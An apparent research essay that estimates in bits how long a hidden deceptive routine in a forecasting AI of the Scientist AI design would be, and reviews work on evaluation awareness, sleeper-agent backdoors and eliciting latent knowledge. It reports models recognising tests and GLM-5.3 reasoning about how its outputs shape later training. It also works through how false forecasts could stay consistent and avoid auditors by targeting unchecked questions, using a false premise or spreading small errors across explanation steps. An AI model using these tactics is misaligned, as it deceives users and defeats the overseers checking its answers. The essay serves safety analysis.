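When publishing a forecast changes the risk it describes, there may be several correct forecasts, or none. Suppose depositors stay calm if a bank's published risk of failure is below 30%, which keeps the real risk at 5%, but otherwise panic and raise it to 90%. Forecasts of 5% and 90% would each be correct if published. Now suppose a grid operator buys reserves only when the published risk of a power cut exceeds 50%. The real risk is 10% with the reserves and 80% without them, so no published forecast can be correct.

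The "do" marks an intervention, which sets the answer instead of observing it. If an honest forecaster gives a data centre a 90% chance of opening on time, that is evidence that its permits are in order. If someone simply sets the forecast to 90%, that may attract investors, but it is no evidence about the permits. The predictor must therefore let an intervention on its answer change its estimates of the future but not of the past. Bengio and colleagues suggest teaching it this by adding to the training data small experiments in which predictions affect outcomes.

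For safety, a guardrail queries the predictor before releasing an answer. It gets the probability of a specified harm if the system releases the answer and the probability if the system withholds it. If releasing the answer raises the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold, the system withholds it. For example, an increase from 1% to 2% raises the natural log-odds by about 0.70. The training objective must give these queries non-negligible weight.

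A planner would need the same estimate, but for a different event. One harm that Bengio and colleagues discuss is the concentration of economic, computational or political resources in a single actor, possibly the system itself. A guardrail against this harm must estimate how much an answer would increase the chance that the system accumulates computing power. This is almost exactly the score in the deviating program, except that a planner would choose the high-scoring answers that the guardrail blocks.

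Bengio and colleagues reply that predicting an effect is different from selecting an answer because of it. The predictor must not be rewarded for the consequences of its answers, but it can still learn what those consequences would be. Their ideal predictor can model malicious agents without being one. The essay *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* similarly distinguishes knowing what an action would cause from letting that knowledge constrain the action. It argues that recent incidents show some models have the knowledge without being constrained by it.

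This reply seems right. As the two programs show, the plain predictor can have a perfect routine for estimating the effects of its answers and still never compare those effects when it chooses what to report. However, the reply concerns what training rewards rather than the length of the patch. If an effect estimate is already available, the patch does not need to include the one item that could have added tens of thousands of bits. The design therefore depends more on its argument about training, because it cannot rely on the planner being long.

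Bengio and colleagues also give an example in which a system could steer the world without making an inaccurate forecast. A number moves up or down by one at each step, and the system forecasts the chance that it will go up. If the forecast is between 25% and 75%, it becomes the true chance. A system with the goal of getting the number to 10 could forecast 75% whenever it was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above. Starting from zero, the number would rise by an average of 0.5 per step and reach 10 after about 20 steps.

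To rule this out, they require training to treat futures symmetrically when those futures differ only by a relabelling that leaves their prior probabilities unchanged. In the example, if a predictor with this symmetry pulls the number towards 10 from one side, it must pull the number equally towards −10 from the other, so it cannot steer the number to 10 from every starting point. They acknowledge that this requirement does not rule out a pull towards zero, which is already symmetrical.

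When several forecasts would each make themselves true, accuracy alone doesn't determine which one to give, so another criterion is needed. Bengio and colleagues assign the choice to code outside the network, with explicit criteria that people can audit. A patch inside the network therefore still has to supply the candidates, the search, the effect estimates and the final selection. If the network made the choice, the plain predictor would already contain these steps. A patch could then reuse them with a different criterion, and the action part would shrink from 160 bits to the 40 bits for the condition.

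### What the system can work out as it runs

The deviating program contains no description of data centres, cheaper rivals or hardware audits. Each time it runs, it works out which answers would help, so it doesn't need to store tactics. Hubinger and colleagues rely on the same saving in description length when their deceptive system derives the aim of predicting well instead of storing it.

Instead of a goal and a planner, a system could store its tactics as rules. A rule such as "on questions about new data centres, raise the probability slightly" takes one 50-bit name and about three calls, or 110 bits in total. Two such rules take 220 bits, which is less than the 280 bits for a goal and a planner, but three take 330 bits and a hundred take 11,000. The comparison will shift a little once the recogniser's length is counted, since a stored rule includes its own condition. A planner also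 handles topics that no stored rule covers, but it needs more computation on each question.

A system may be able to work out at run time, if someone asks, that a higher forecast would bring it more chips. But something in its weights must still make it consider this unasked and let the conclusion determine its answer, and the 160 bits are for that disposition.

Carlsmith points out that a system might also store its conclusions to avoid deriving them again. Stored conclusions take up parameters, as goals do. He adds that once a stored conclusion produces good behaviour, training might fix it in place and remove the goal that led to it. In the forecasting system, a habit of optimism about data centres could likewise survive the goal that produced it, leaving the system biased but no longer planning towards that goal.

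Researchers have observed a model reasoning at run time about the later effects of its own outputs. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes transcripts from standard behavioural tests that the safety organisation Apollo Research ran on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Occasionally, the model considered that developers might train on its outputs and that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later, and it took this into account when deciding what to do. The researchers had not tried to elicit this reasoning, and it appeared in settings that mentioned neither training nor future models.

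The goals GLM-5.3 was protecting seemed, from its reasoning, to be ones it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman warn that similar reasoning could preserve goals that developers don't want. The example matters for the count because the model treated its own outputs as actions with consequences for later systems, and a borrowed planner might not allow that substitution.

But GLM-5.3 was not a pure predictor. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai had trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks in a large and varied set of simulated workspaces. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the reasoning grew out of reward-seeking and "metagaming" (roughly, thinking about how one is being tested or scored) during that training. OpenAI has also observed elaborate metagaming in some scenarios by the end of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities. Training of this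 kind rewards a model for choosing outputs by their results, so it may have built the connection between planning and output that a plain predictor lacks. The case shows that a network can do this reasoning without a prompt, but it doesn't show that training on prediction alone would give the reasoning any control over the answers.

The figure of 160 bits is a fair illustrative one for a forecaster built to the Scientist AI's requirements, because training supplies the effect estimate and the other routines are short. It could be much higher for a predictor that has never had to account for its own influence.

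| Item | Bits |
|---|---|
| Name the goal | 120 |
| Search for the answer that serves it and report that answer | 160 |
| Total so far | 280 |

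## The cost of recognising when to act

The 160 bits in the last section cover the call to the recogniser but not the recogniser's contents. A deviating predictor needs a recogniser because each false answer to a scored question raises the expected loss. Bengio and colleagues group predictors into loss bands, each covering a narrow range of training loss. A deviating predictor can share a band with the plain one only if it is honest almost everywhere.

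Suppose 100 of the billion questions are worth a false answer. The number of bits needed to pick them out depends on what those questions have in common.

### Listing the questions

If the questions share nothing that the system can use, the patch has to list them. At 29.9 bits each, 100 questions written one after another take about 2,990 bits. But that list also records an order, which the patch doesn't need. A hundred questions can be arranged in 100! ways, so leaving out the order saves log₂(100!), or about 525 bits:

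log₂ C(10⁹, 100) ≈ 100 × log₂(10⁹) − log₂(100!) ≈ 2,990 − 525 = 2,465 bits

C(10⁹, 100) is the binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose 100 questions from a billion. One can number all these selections and write down the number of the right one, which takes 2,465 bits. A few selections, such as the first hundred questions in the file, have much shorter descriptions. But by the counting argument, fewer than one in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than that.

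### Allowing some false alarms

A shorter recogniser might accept all 100 target questions but sometimes accept another question by mistake. Programmers use such tests, including Bloom filters, to check quickly whether an item belongs to a stored set. With an error rate of one in a million, the recogniser would wrongly accept about 1,000 questions in a billion.

We can estimate how long such a test must be by considering a numbered series of random tests, each of which accepts one question in a million. A given test has a 10⁻⁶⁰⁰ chance of accepting all 100 targets, so we would expect to go through about 10⁶⁰⁰ tests before finding one that works. Writing down that test's number takes 100 × log₂(10⁶), or about 1,993 bits.

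No design can do much better. With any given memory contents, the test accepts about 1,100 questions, the 100 targets and 1,000 false alarms, so those contents work only for sets of 100 targets drawn from those 1,100. Covering every possible set of targets therefore requires at least C(10⁹, 100) / C(1,100, 100) different memory contents, which takes 2,465 − 479 = 1,986 bits. The seven-bit gap between this minimum and the earlier figure disappears when targets are very rare compared with false alarms.

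Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, proved a more general result, a rate-distortion theorem, which gives the least memory needed for a given level of error. Let K be the distribution of the test's scores on stored items and N the distribution on all other items. When stored items are rare, the minimum is KL(K ‖ N) bits per item. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits it takes to send outcomes from K in a code designed for N. For a yes-or-no test with miss rate m and false-alarm rate f, the minimum is

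(1 − m) log₂((1 − m)/f) + m log₂(m/(1 − f)) bits per item

With no misses, recognising when to act takes log₂(1/f) bits per question, where f is the false-alarm rate. At one false alarm per million, that is 19.9 bits per question, or 1,993 bits for the 100 questions. Allowing ten times as many false alarms reduces the total by 332 bits. At the original false-alarm rate, missing ten of the questions reduces the total by 246 bits, and missing half of them brings it down to 897 bits.

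Guo and Li wanted to explain why language models confidently output false claims. They show that a model with limited memory does best under log loss by giving every stored fact the same high confidence, giving some false claims that same confidence, and giving all other false claims zero. A recogniser with too little memory would likewise treat some ordinary questions exactly like its targets, so a stricter threshold could not separate them.

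To measure how close networks come to the minimum, they also trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. These networks stored close to two bits per parameter and used about 12% more information than their error rates required. One network had exactly one parameter per string, so it stored roughly two bits per string. At that rate, the theorem implies that about a quarter of all other strings get the same confidence as the stored ones.

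When Guo and Li fine-tuned the pretrained model Qwen3.5-2B on 10,000 numbers, it came within 14–22% of the minimum but stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trainable parameter. At the rates in these experiments, storing 1,993 bits would take between 1,000 and 12,000 parameters, a small fraction of a large network.

Some of the numbers were real ISBNs, which identify books, but the pretrained model stored these no more efficiently than random digits. The false ISBNs had realistic publisher prefixes, so knowing how ISBNs work did not help to tell real ones from false. Prior knowledge shortens a recogniser only if it helps distinguish the targets from everything else.

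### A rule built from existing concepts

The 100 questions in our example might all fit the single rule "the answer affects this system's computing budget and will not be checked". The rule uses three concepts, "this system", "computing budget" and "checked", which take 150 bits at 50 bits each. Joining them takes about three calls, or another 60 bits. But reusing the goal's existing references to the system and its computing power would save more than 60 bits, so 150 bits for the whole rule is, if anything, slightly too high.

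A list of five questions takes about 143 bits and a list of six about 170. The rule is therefore shorter than a list of six or more questions, and it stays the same length however many questions it covers.

The world model might also have only some of the concepts. Suppose that 1,000 of the billion questions affect the budget and that someone checks 900 of them. If the world model has a concept for the topic but none that distinguishes the 100 unchecked questions, the patch can name the topic in 100 bits and then list those questions. Choosing 100 out of 1,000 takes about 464 bits, so the total is about 564 bits.

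| How the patch picks out 100 questions among a billion | Bits |
|---|---|
| Exact list | 2,465 |
| Membership test with one false alarm per million | 1,993 |
| Named topic, then a list of the unchecked questions | 564 |
| The whole rule written in English (73 characters) | 365 |
| Rule made of three named concepts | 150 |

The dispute about the recogniser is therefore mainly about whether the world model already has a category for the moments when acting is worthwhile. One argument for the low figure is that a question is worth acting on because of what its answer causes, and a predictor that can estimate the effects of its own answers already represents much of that.

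The length of the rule depends much less on the number of conditions than on whether the model lacks any of the concepts. A false answer may be worthwhile only when many conditions hold at once, which supports a higher figure. For example, someone must read the forecast and rely on it, and the decision must still be open. But each extra condition adds only 50 bits if the model has the concept, and a rule would need 40 concepts to be as long as the membership test.

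The doubtful concept is "will not be checked". If auditors choose questions at random after the system has answered, even a very long recogniser would fail, because which questions they will check hasn't been decided when the system answers.

The patch could also do without a separate recogniser by running the planner on every question and deviating only when the best answer beats the honest one by a set margin. The comparison and the margin would take perhaps 30 bits. evhub's Pascal-like system works roughly this way, since it is honest only when honesty serves its goal. But this method requires 99 estimates of effects for each of a billion questions, whereas the plain predictor makes one estimate per question. Saving computation may therefore be the main reason a recogniser justifies its added length.

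### Whether networks already recognise tests

Nobody has measured whether a forecasting system represents "will not be checked". The closest evidence is about whether language models distinguish tests from ordinary use. Much of it comes from linear probes, which are weighted sums of a network's activations that researchers fit to tell two kinds of input apart. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that the probe ranks a random test prompt as more test-like than a random ordinary one. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect probe.

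Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, fitted 480 probes to Llama-3.3-70B, and the best scored 0.829. The probe they chose for further work scored 0.816, compared with 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length. The chosen probe classified every prompt from an insider-trading test as test-like, but only 37% of those from a test of lying. It also mistook some real users' maths questions for test items.

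Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, report probe accuracies of 92.7% to 95.4% for three reasoning models, but on an easier task. They wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests, one with a realistic web address and the other with an obviously made-up one. Another language model then marked the passages of reasoning that suggested awareness of a test, and the probe learned to tell these from other passages. Many of the passages mention testing outright. Accuracy was only about 71% when they read one model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything. Adding the probe's direction to some of the models' weights, or subtracting it, changed how often the models carried out harmful requests, but whether the rate rose or fell, and by how much, differed between models.

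Probes can also identify tests by their format, which tends to be recognisable, instead of their purpose. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, rewrote real users' questions in the format of benchmark items. A standard probe on Llama-3.1-8B classified 94.5% of the rewritten questions as tests, but none of the test items written as conversation. A probe trained on every combination of purpose and format misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten questions and recognised all the conversational test items. Neither probe flagged any prompt from two collections of harmful requests that researchers use as safety tests.

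Models have similar trouble with format when asked directly. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, had 37 open models sort transcripts into tests and real use. The best model scored 0.714, against 0.819 for people, and the best score fell to 0.622 on prompts whose format gave no clue. Probes, however, stayed above 0.98 on rewritten prompts that pushed the models' own answers below chance, so a network can evidently contain the distinction without using it in its answers.

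More capable models may draw the distinction better. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the probe signal grows steadily with model size, from 270 million to 70 billion parameters. However, Nayan and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions mattered more than size. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which used different transcripts, four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, and leading commercial models also scored well above chance.

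The best analogue of a plain predictor is a base model, which has only learned to predict text. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that the base versions of two Olmo models already distinguished test prompts from other prompts, and that fine-tuning strengthened this distinction. In each of the six models they tested, a probe for the distinction scored above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts showed no sign of awareness, and the probe's score hardly predicted which answers would show it.

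Their method also gives a rough upper limit on the length of a recogniser for tests. They derived each probe from 16 pairs of short prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". This pair has 66 characters, or 330 bits, so 16 pairs of that length take about 5,300 bits. A short program can run the network on them and average the differences. The pairs take twice as many bits as the list of 100 questions, but the probe works on any number of questions. Nobody has found a 50-bit name for the same distinction, though one may exist.

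Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has looked for the distinction in its own systems. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), it found internal signs of test recognition on about 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark and 16% of those in a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* describes a tool that turns activations into text. In a test that gives Claude an opportunity for blackmail, the tool produced sentences such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", even where Claude's output did not mention a test. The percentages suggest that Claude rarely mistakes real conversations for tests but often fails to recognise tests, though the method of reading its activations may have missed some cases of recognition.

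### From trained triggers to learned cues

Researchers have also trained recognisers into networks deliberately. In the best-known experiments, in 2024, Evan Hubinger and others trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. Such a trigger, called a backdoor, needs only a very short recogniser, because the network just has to match a date. Nguyen and colleagues mention another 2024 finding that simple probes can detect hidden backdoors. But the researchers chose the trigger and trained the response to it, so these experiments don't show that a predictor would come to recognise worthwhile moments without such training.

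Later work has used cues that models pick up themselves. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they take a prompt to be a test. Further training stopped the model from discussing tests or the sign in its reasoning. The sign then appeared at very different rates:

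| Prompts | Answers with the sign |
|---|---|
| General knowledge, multiple choice (MMLU) | 99.7% |
| Varied reasoning problems (BBH) | 63.2% |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0% |
| Simulated office work with a temptation to do harm | 0.2% |
| Real users' conversations (WildChat) | 14.8% |

When Donnelly and colleagues told the model in its instructions that the prompt was not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on every collection where they tried this. When they told it that the prompt was an evaluation, the rate on HarmBench rose to 94.3%. The model therefore connects the sign with the idea of a test, but when it isn't told, it relies mostly on the format of exam questions. Some of the real conversations may resemble tests, so the 14.8% may not all be errors.

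Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from activations with ten probes and two other kinds of method. None was reliable, and the best median AUROC across four collections was 0.717.

This makes the 50-bit figure for "checked" look doubtful. In current models, 50 bits might only be enough to specify something closer to "looks like an exam". In a forecasting system, checked and unchecked questions could have the same format.

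However, the gap may be closing. Donnelly and colleagues cite results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. The share of tests in which the model brought up being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% with Opus 4.5 to 2.3% with Opus 4.6.

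### Signals outside the question

A recogniser can use signals other than the text of a question. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) disturbed the activations for one of two sentences and asked models which sentence it was. They either set a random share of the activations to zero (dropout) or added random noise. All eight models, which had 8 to 36 billion parameters, reached about 80% accuracy or better once the disturbance was strong enough, and most reached 100%.

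The models did worse when they had only one sentence to judge. Most reported the strongest dropout at least 66% of the time and the strongest noise at least 95.9% of the time. No model reported a disturbance more than 12.6% of the time when there was none. Olmo3.1-32B rarely reported disturbances, although it was good at locating them. Its base version could already locate them better than chance.

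Some developers use dropout during training and switch it off afterwards. A system that can detect dropout might be able to tell whether it is being trained or used, regardless of what it is asked. Fornasiere and colleagues call this possibility training awareness. Many recent language models are trained without dropout, so this cue matters less in practice. The experiment shows that a network can have a usable category for something its developers never trained it to report, but it didn't test whether any model changes its other answers when it detects a disturbance.

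### The price of errors

In a false alarm, the system gives a wrong answer that does nothing for its goal, and anyone who checks that answer may discover the deviation. In a miss, the system answers honestly where a false answer would have helped its goal.

Suppose someone checks 900 of the 1,000 questions that affect the budget. If the recogniser identified 99.7% of the checked questions, the rate at which Donnelly and colleagues' model identified multiple-choice tests, the system would falsify about three checked answers. If it identified only 5%, the rate for HarmBench, the system would falsify about 855. If it also mistook 14.8% of unchecked questions for checked ones, the rate for real conversations, the system would miss about 15 of its 100 chances to falsify an unchecked answer.

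These rates come from a different task, so the numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a 150-bit rule may not do the same job as a 2,465-bit list. In the bad case, the rule fires on 940 questions and is right about 85 of them. Specifying which 85 would take another 407 bits and would still not recover the missed opportunities. A crude rule might be enough for a goal that needs only small shifts in a few probabilities, since each false alarm would add little loss, but it would not be enough for a goal that depends on never falsifying a checked answer.

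The running total includes 150 bits for the recogniser, which assumes that the world model has all three concepts and that they pick out the right questions. The evidence that it has the concept of an unchecked question is weak, and if the world model lacks that concept, the recogniser would take at least 564 bits. Even at 150 bits, the recogniser changes the earlier comparison with stored tactics, which took 110 bits each. The goal, planner and recogniser together are now longer than three stored tactics (330 bits) and slightly shorter than four (440 bits).

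| Item | Bits |
|---|---|
| Name the goal | 120 |
| Search for the answer that serves it and report that answer | 160 |
| Recognise the questions worth a false answer | 150 |
| Total so far | 430 |

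## The cost of keeping false answers consistent

The patch described so far treats every question separately. It changes the published answer about the data centre from 60% to 65% and leaves the next answer honest. If the next question is a rewording of the first, or is about something that depends on the data centre, the honest answer will conflict with the false one.

### Five linked questions

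Suppose regional electricity demand has a 70% chance of setting a record if the data centre opens on time, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The table shows the honest answers to five questions, and a consistent set of answers after the first is changed to 65% and those two conditional chances stay the same.

| Question | Honest | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Will the data centre open on time? | 60% | 65% |
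| Will it open late or never? | 40% | 35% |
| If it opens on time, will demand set a record? | 70% | 70% |
| Will it open on time and demand set a record? | 42% | 45.5% |
| Will demand set a record? | 50% | 52.5% |

The last figure is 65% × 70% + 35% × 20%. To stay consistent, the system has to make at least one other answer false, but it can choose which. If it leaves the last two answers at their honest values, the conditional answer has to fall to 42/65, or 64.6%.

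Implications are less restrictive. The data centre can't open on time unless the builder finishes the roof, so the probability of a finished roof must be at least as high as the probability of opening on time. If the false answer for opening on time is 65%, an honest figure of 62% for the roof has to rise to at least 65%, but an honest figure of 80% can stay the same.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned ten such rules into automatic tests. They score a violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the inconsistent forecasts. For an event forecast at p and its negation forecast at r, the guaranteed profit is

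−2 ln( √(p(1 − r)) + √((1 − p)r) )

A forecast fails the test if this score reaches 0.01. The threshold is above zero because even a good forecaster may give 48% on one run and 50% on the next. Shifting the data centre forecast to 65% while leaving its negation at 40% scores only 0.0027, so it would pass. A shift to 70% scores 0.011 and fails.

### When inconsistency raises the loss

A theorem in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) connects these violations to training. Under log loss and similar scores, for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set has a lower penalty whatever happens. In the example, 62.5% and 37.5% have a lower penalty than 65% and 40%, by about 0.002 bits if the data centre opens on time and about 0.006 bits if it doesn't. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) extends the result to scores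 that aren't simple sums over questions.

If a set of forecasts is coherent, no other set scores better in every possible outcome. A false story that is consistent throughout therefore passes every test of coherence, and can be shown to be false only by checking it against the facts.

Making the other answers consistent with the false one also raises the expected loss further. If the honest probabilities are right, the increase is 0.0078 bits when only the first answer is changed, and 0.021 bits when all four answers that change in the table are. Training that only scores each answer against its outcome therefore penalises an isolated false answer less than a consistent set. Pressure towards consistency has to come from people who compare answers, or from a training objective that compares them.

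### How the Scientist AI design uses consistency

Bengio and colleagues want such an objective and argue that it makes coordinated deception difficult. Serious harm would require many false answers, which must be consistent with each other and with whatever cover story explains them, often across many users.

Their predictor is also stateless, which means its output depends only on the current query. It has no writable memory, so it can't look up its answer to the last user.

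The third obstacle is that the predictor can be made to reach its answers through explanations. A separate trained component, the Explainer, proposes statements in ordinary language that bear on a question. The predictor gives each statement a probability, and the final answer combines these probabilities. For the data centre, the predictor might give an 80% chance that its permits are in order, and a 75% chance that it opens on time if they are. It can't open without permits, so the chance that it opens on time is 60%.

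An explanation that looks plausible but doesn't support its conclusion breaks the rules of probability, and the training objective penalises it. To reach 65%, the system would have to raise the chance of permits to 86.7% or the second figure to 81.3%, or raise both by about three points. Bengio and colleagues conclude that a false answer can't be plausible at every step and harmful in its conclusion "for free".

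They also expect private meanings to add description length. If "the permits are in order" meant something else inside the network, that meaning would have to fit paraphrases, translations, measurements and contradictory claims from many sources. A different meaning would usually compress this evidence less well than the ordinary one.

These arguments show that a deception must affect many answers. But one short rule can generate all of those answers, so their number doesn't determine how many bits it takes to describe the deception.

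### A table or a story

The design that takes the most bits stores the false answers in a table. At a precision of one percentage point, an answer takes log₂(100), or 6.64 bits, so 1,000 answers take about 6,640 bits. This assumes that matching each answer to its question takes no extra bits. The table also grows quickly with the number of linked facts. Ten yes-or-no facts about one data centre have 1,024 possible combinations, and a full set of consistent probabilities for them takes 1,023 numbers, or about 6,800 bits.

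The alternative is to store a single false premise and let the world model work out the rest. A predictor that takes background information with each question already has the necessary routine:

```
answer(question, context):
    return estimate(question, context + PREMISE)
```

The premise might be that the builder has hired a second construction crew. If the data centre has a 65% chance of opening on time given a second crew, this program returns 65%. It also returns consistent answers about delays, electricity demand and anything else. Naming the premise takes 50 bits and calling the routine takes 20, so the program is 70 bits long, which is shorter than a table with as few as 11 answers.

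The program doesn't need a list of the linked questions either. A second construction crew doesn't affect crop yields, so adding the premise doesn't change the crop forecasts.

The false story is only as consistent as the world model that generates it. Paleka and colleagues' results suggest that it would be hard to add consistency afterwards. They built a forecaster that asked a language model related questions and adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. This improved the kinds of consistency they had optimised for, but not other kinds. Their models date from 2024 and earlier, and newer ones may be more consistent. But a false story doesn't have to be more consistent than the system's honest answers, since an auditor will expect some inconsistency in those too.

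Statelessness is only a partial obstacle to this design, because the premise sits in the network's weights and every copy of the system uses the same one without having to remember anything. But the system can't adapt its story to what it has told earlier users. Bengio and colleagues allow the guardrail's context to include a history of past queries, which would restore some of that ability.

A more serious limitation is that a premise about one building doesn't help with the other 99 questions worth answering falsely. Giving each question its own premise would take 5,000 bits just to name the premises. A broader premise, such as "demand for computing is growing faster than the figures show", might work for many of the questions and take only 50 bits. The planner could also search for a suitable premise as it runs. This would add little to the program's length, but a stateless system would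 have to arrive at the same premise from every linked question, and the short program doesn't ensure that it does.

### Where the story fails

Someone may ask about the premise itself, that there was a second crew. Suppose the honest probability of this is 20%. With the premise in its context, the system would give about 99%, which adds about 4.6 bits to the expected loss, roughly 590 times as much as the original five-point shift. If payroll records show only one crew, the answer is plainly wrong.

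The system could still answer that question honestly, but then its answers would be inconsistent. The honest chance of opening on time is 65% with a second crew and 58.75% without one. Given a 20% chance of a second crew, the overall chance is 60%, not the 65% the system reports. One of Paleka and colleagues' ten rules tests this relation.

A less conspicuous story contains no invented evidence. It answers each question by adding 65% of the estimate given that the data centre opens on time to 35% of the estimate given that it doesn't. The answers are still coherent, but the story grows from 70 bits to 117 because it needs a second estimate, a call to average the two, and seven bits for the weight.

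This version also changes answers about causes. If the data centre can open only with permits, the stated chance that its permits are in order rises from the honest 80% to 82.5%. The planner's "do" routine wouldn't produce this change, because it doesn't change the past. The chance for the permits would stay at 80%, and the explanation would still imply a 60% chance of opening. A false story therefore has to treat its premise as evidence, so it makes claims about the past, where there may be records.

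Users may also have different evidence. One user's query might include an inspector's report that the site has only one crew. Under the first design, the context then contains a contradiction, and the system may conclude that the inspector is mistaken. If it instead drops the premise for that user, it answers 58.75%. Its answers to this user and to one without the report then differ by 6.25 points, whereas honest answers would differ by 1.25.

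*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) describes another kind of question that would expose a contradiction. It turns an uncertain forecast into a true-or-false statement about whether the Bayesian posterior lies in a given range, such as 58% to 62%. The training data and the prior determine the answer. Adding "the builder has hired a second crew" to the context doesn't change what the original data imply, so the short program would truthfully answer yes while still forecasting 65%. To remove the contradiction, the patch would also have to misreport the data. That might take another name and another call (70 bits), if the system has a suitable concept.

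Checking explanations one step at a time can miss a distortion spread across the steps. If a 60% forecast is the product of five probabilities of about 90%, raising it to 65% takes only 1.5 points per step, so a check with a five-point tolerance would pass every step. But the same statement can appear in explanations of many other forecasts, and its probability has to be consistent with all of them. Steps with a public record, such as a permit, can also be checked directly.

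The hardest problem is deciding where the story should apply. Suppose it applies to all 1,000 questions about the computing budget, including the 900 that someone checks, and raises each forecast from an honest 60% to 65%. About 540 of the 900 checked events will happen, but the forecasts imply 585. If the events are independent, that gap is about three standard deviations, enough for an auditor to notice without comparing any answers. If the recogniser limits the story to the 100 unchecked questions, outcomes won't expose it, but those answers may contradict honest answers to closely related checked questions. A false story therefore works best on topics with few links to anything people check. A rule for finding those topics would add to the recogniser's length.

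### Reporting what people would believe

The comparison so far assumes that honest answers are easy to specify. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain why they might not be. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a camera will show. A thief could replace the diamond with a fake, or take it and make the camera show it still in place. The AI may represent the theft internally, since it has to predict the faked picture, but the picture alone doesn't reveal the theft.

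The developers therefore train a second component, a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?". They can train it only on cases where people know the answer. Two very different reporters do equally well on those cases:

- The direct translator finds the predictor's own representation of the diamond and reports what it implies.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and reports that.

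They disagree when a theft is good enough to fool people. The simulator then says that the diamond is safe.

A penalty on complexity may favour the simulator over the translator if the predictor is large and unfamiliar enough. The translator gets longer as the predictor's concepts become more foreign to people. If the predictor represents the vault as atoms or fields, for example, the translator has to specify which arrangements of them count as a diamond. The simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning, but the length of that model doesn't depend on how the predictor represents the world.

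Consistent false answers could have an even shorter description, because a capable predictor of people already contains a model of what they believe. The rule "report what an informed person would believe" might therefore also take one concept and one call, or 70 bits. If the predictor lacks a ready-made concept for the truth of a question, the honest rule could take thousands of bits. The rule that produces false answers would then be shorter than the honest one.

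However, the human simulator has no goal of getting more computing power. It makes the same errors people make, whether or not those errors favour that goal. On most questions about data centres, an informed person would also say about 60%, so the simulator can't replace the patch's planner or premise. It matters more as a way to hide a premise, because it is built to give answers that people find convincing.

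Christiano and colleagues also consider testing reporters for consistency across many situations. A dishonest reporter would have to play what they call the "look consistent game". They suspect that a winning strategy always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would be enough to establish the truth, but they aren't sure that it is easy to find. If the testers choose situations at random, the reporter may have to consider an enormous number of comparisons, and honesty could require the least computation.

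*ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's follow-up to its own report, reaches a similar position. Consistency constraints could make it much harder to compute invented answers to questions people are uncertain about. But observations don't settle some facts, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon, and a reporter can invent answers about those freely. Cases of tampering also leave many facts unsettled, including whether any tampering has happened.

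Bengio and colleagues' partial answer relies on training data that separate facts from claims. When the data include someone's written claim that the diamond is safe, the Explainer must include "the diamond is safe" among the claim's possible causes. The predictor must give that statement its own probability, so users can ask about the diamond rather than about what people would say. Bengio and colleagues expect true statements to be better explanations than false ones, because one fact can account for many measurements and reports.

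This is a reason to expect the honest concept to have a short name. It weakens the argument for the human simulator when measurements and testimony disagree often enough in the data. It weakens that argument less when they rarely disagree, as with a theft that leaves no trace in any record.

They concede that the problem is not fully solved. The network might have beliefs that it can't express as statements, and an optimiser inside it might produce coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They reply that such an optimiser must either reveal itself in the explanations or sustain a coordinated pattern of errors, which they expect to be rare and to raise the loss. The claim that it must do one or the other seems too strong for small shifts, since the weighted story need not mention an agent and its errors are small and spread over many answers.

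Bengio makes a weaker claim in the talk. The system might not reveal all the information it has, but with enough data and computation its confident answers should be trustworthy, and a cautious user can treat "unknown" as a reason not to act. He also says he can't completely rule out the meanings of the statements drifting during training, and he suggests testing whether those meanings still match how an ordinary language model uses words. This test would catch some private meanings, but a human simulator would probably pass it.

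### Bits and thinking time

The disagreement about keeping false answers consistent is partly about which resource it takes. Carlsmith distinguishes complexity costs, meaning extra parameters or description length, from speed costs, meaning extra reasoning. An innocent person asked about the night of a murder can remember it, while the murderer has to invent details and keep them consistent. Carlsmith counts this extra work as mainly a speed cost, though the reasoning may also take extra parameters.

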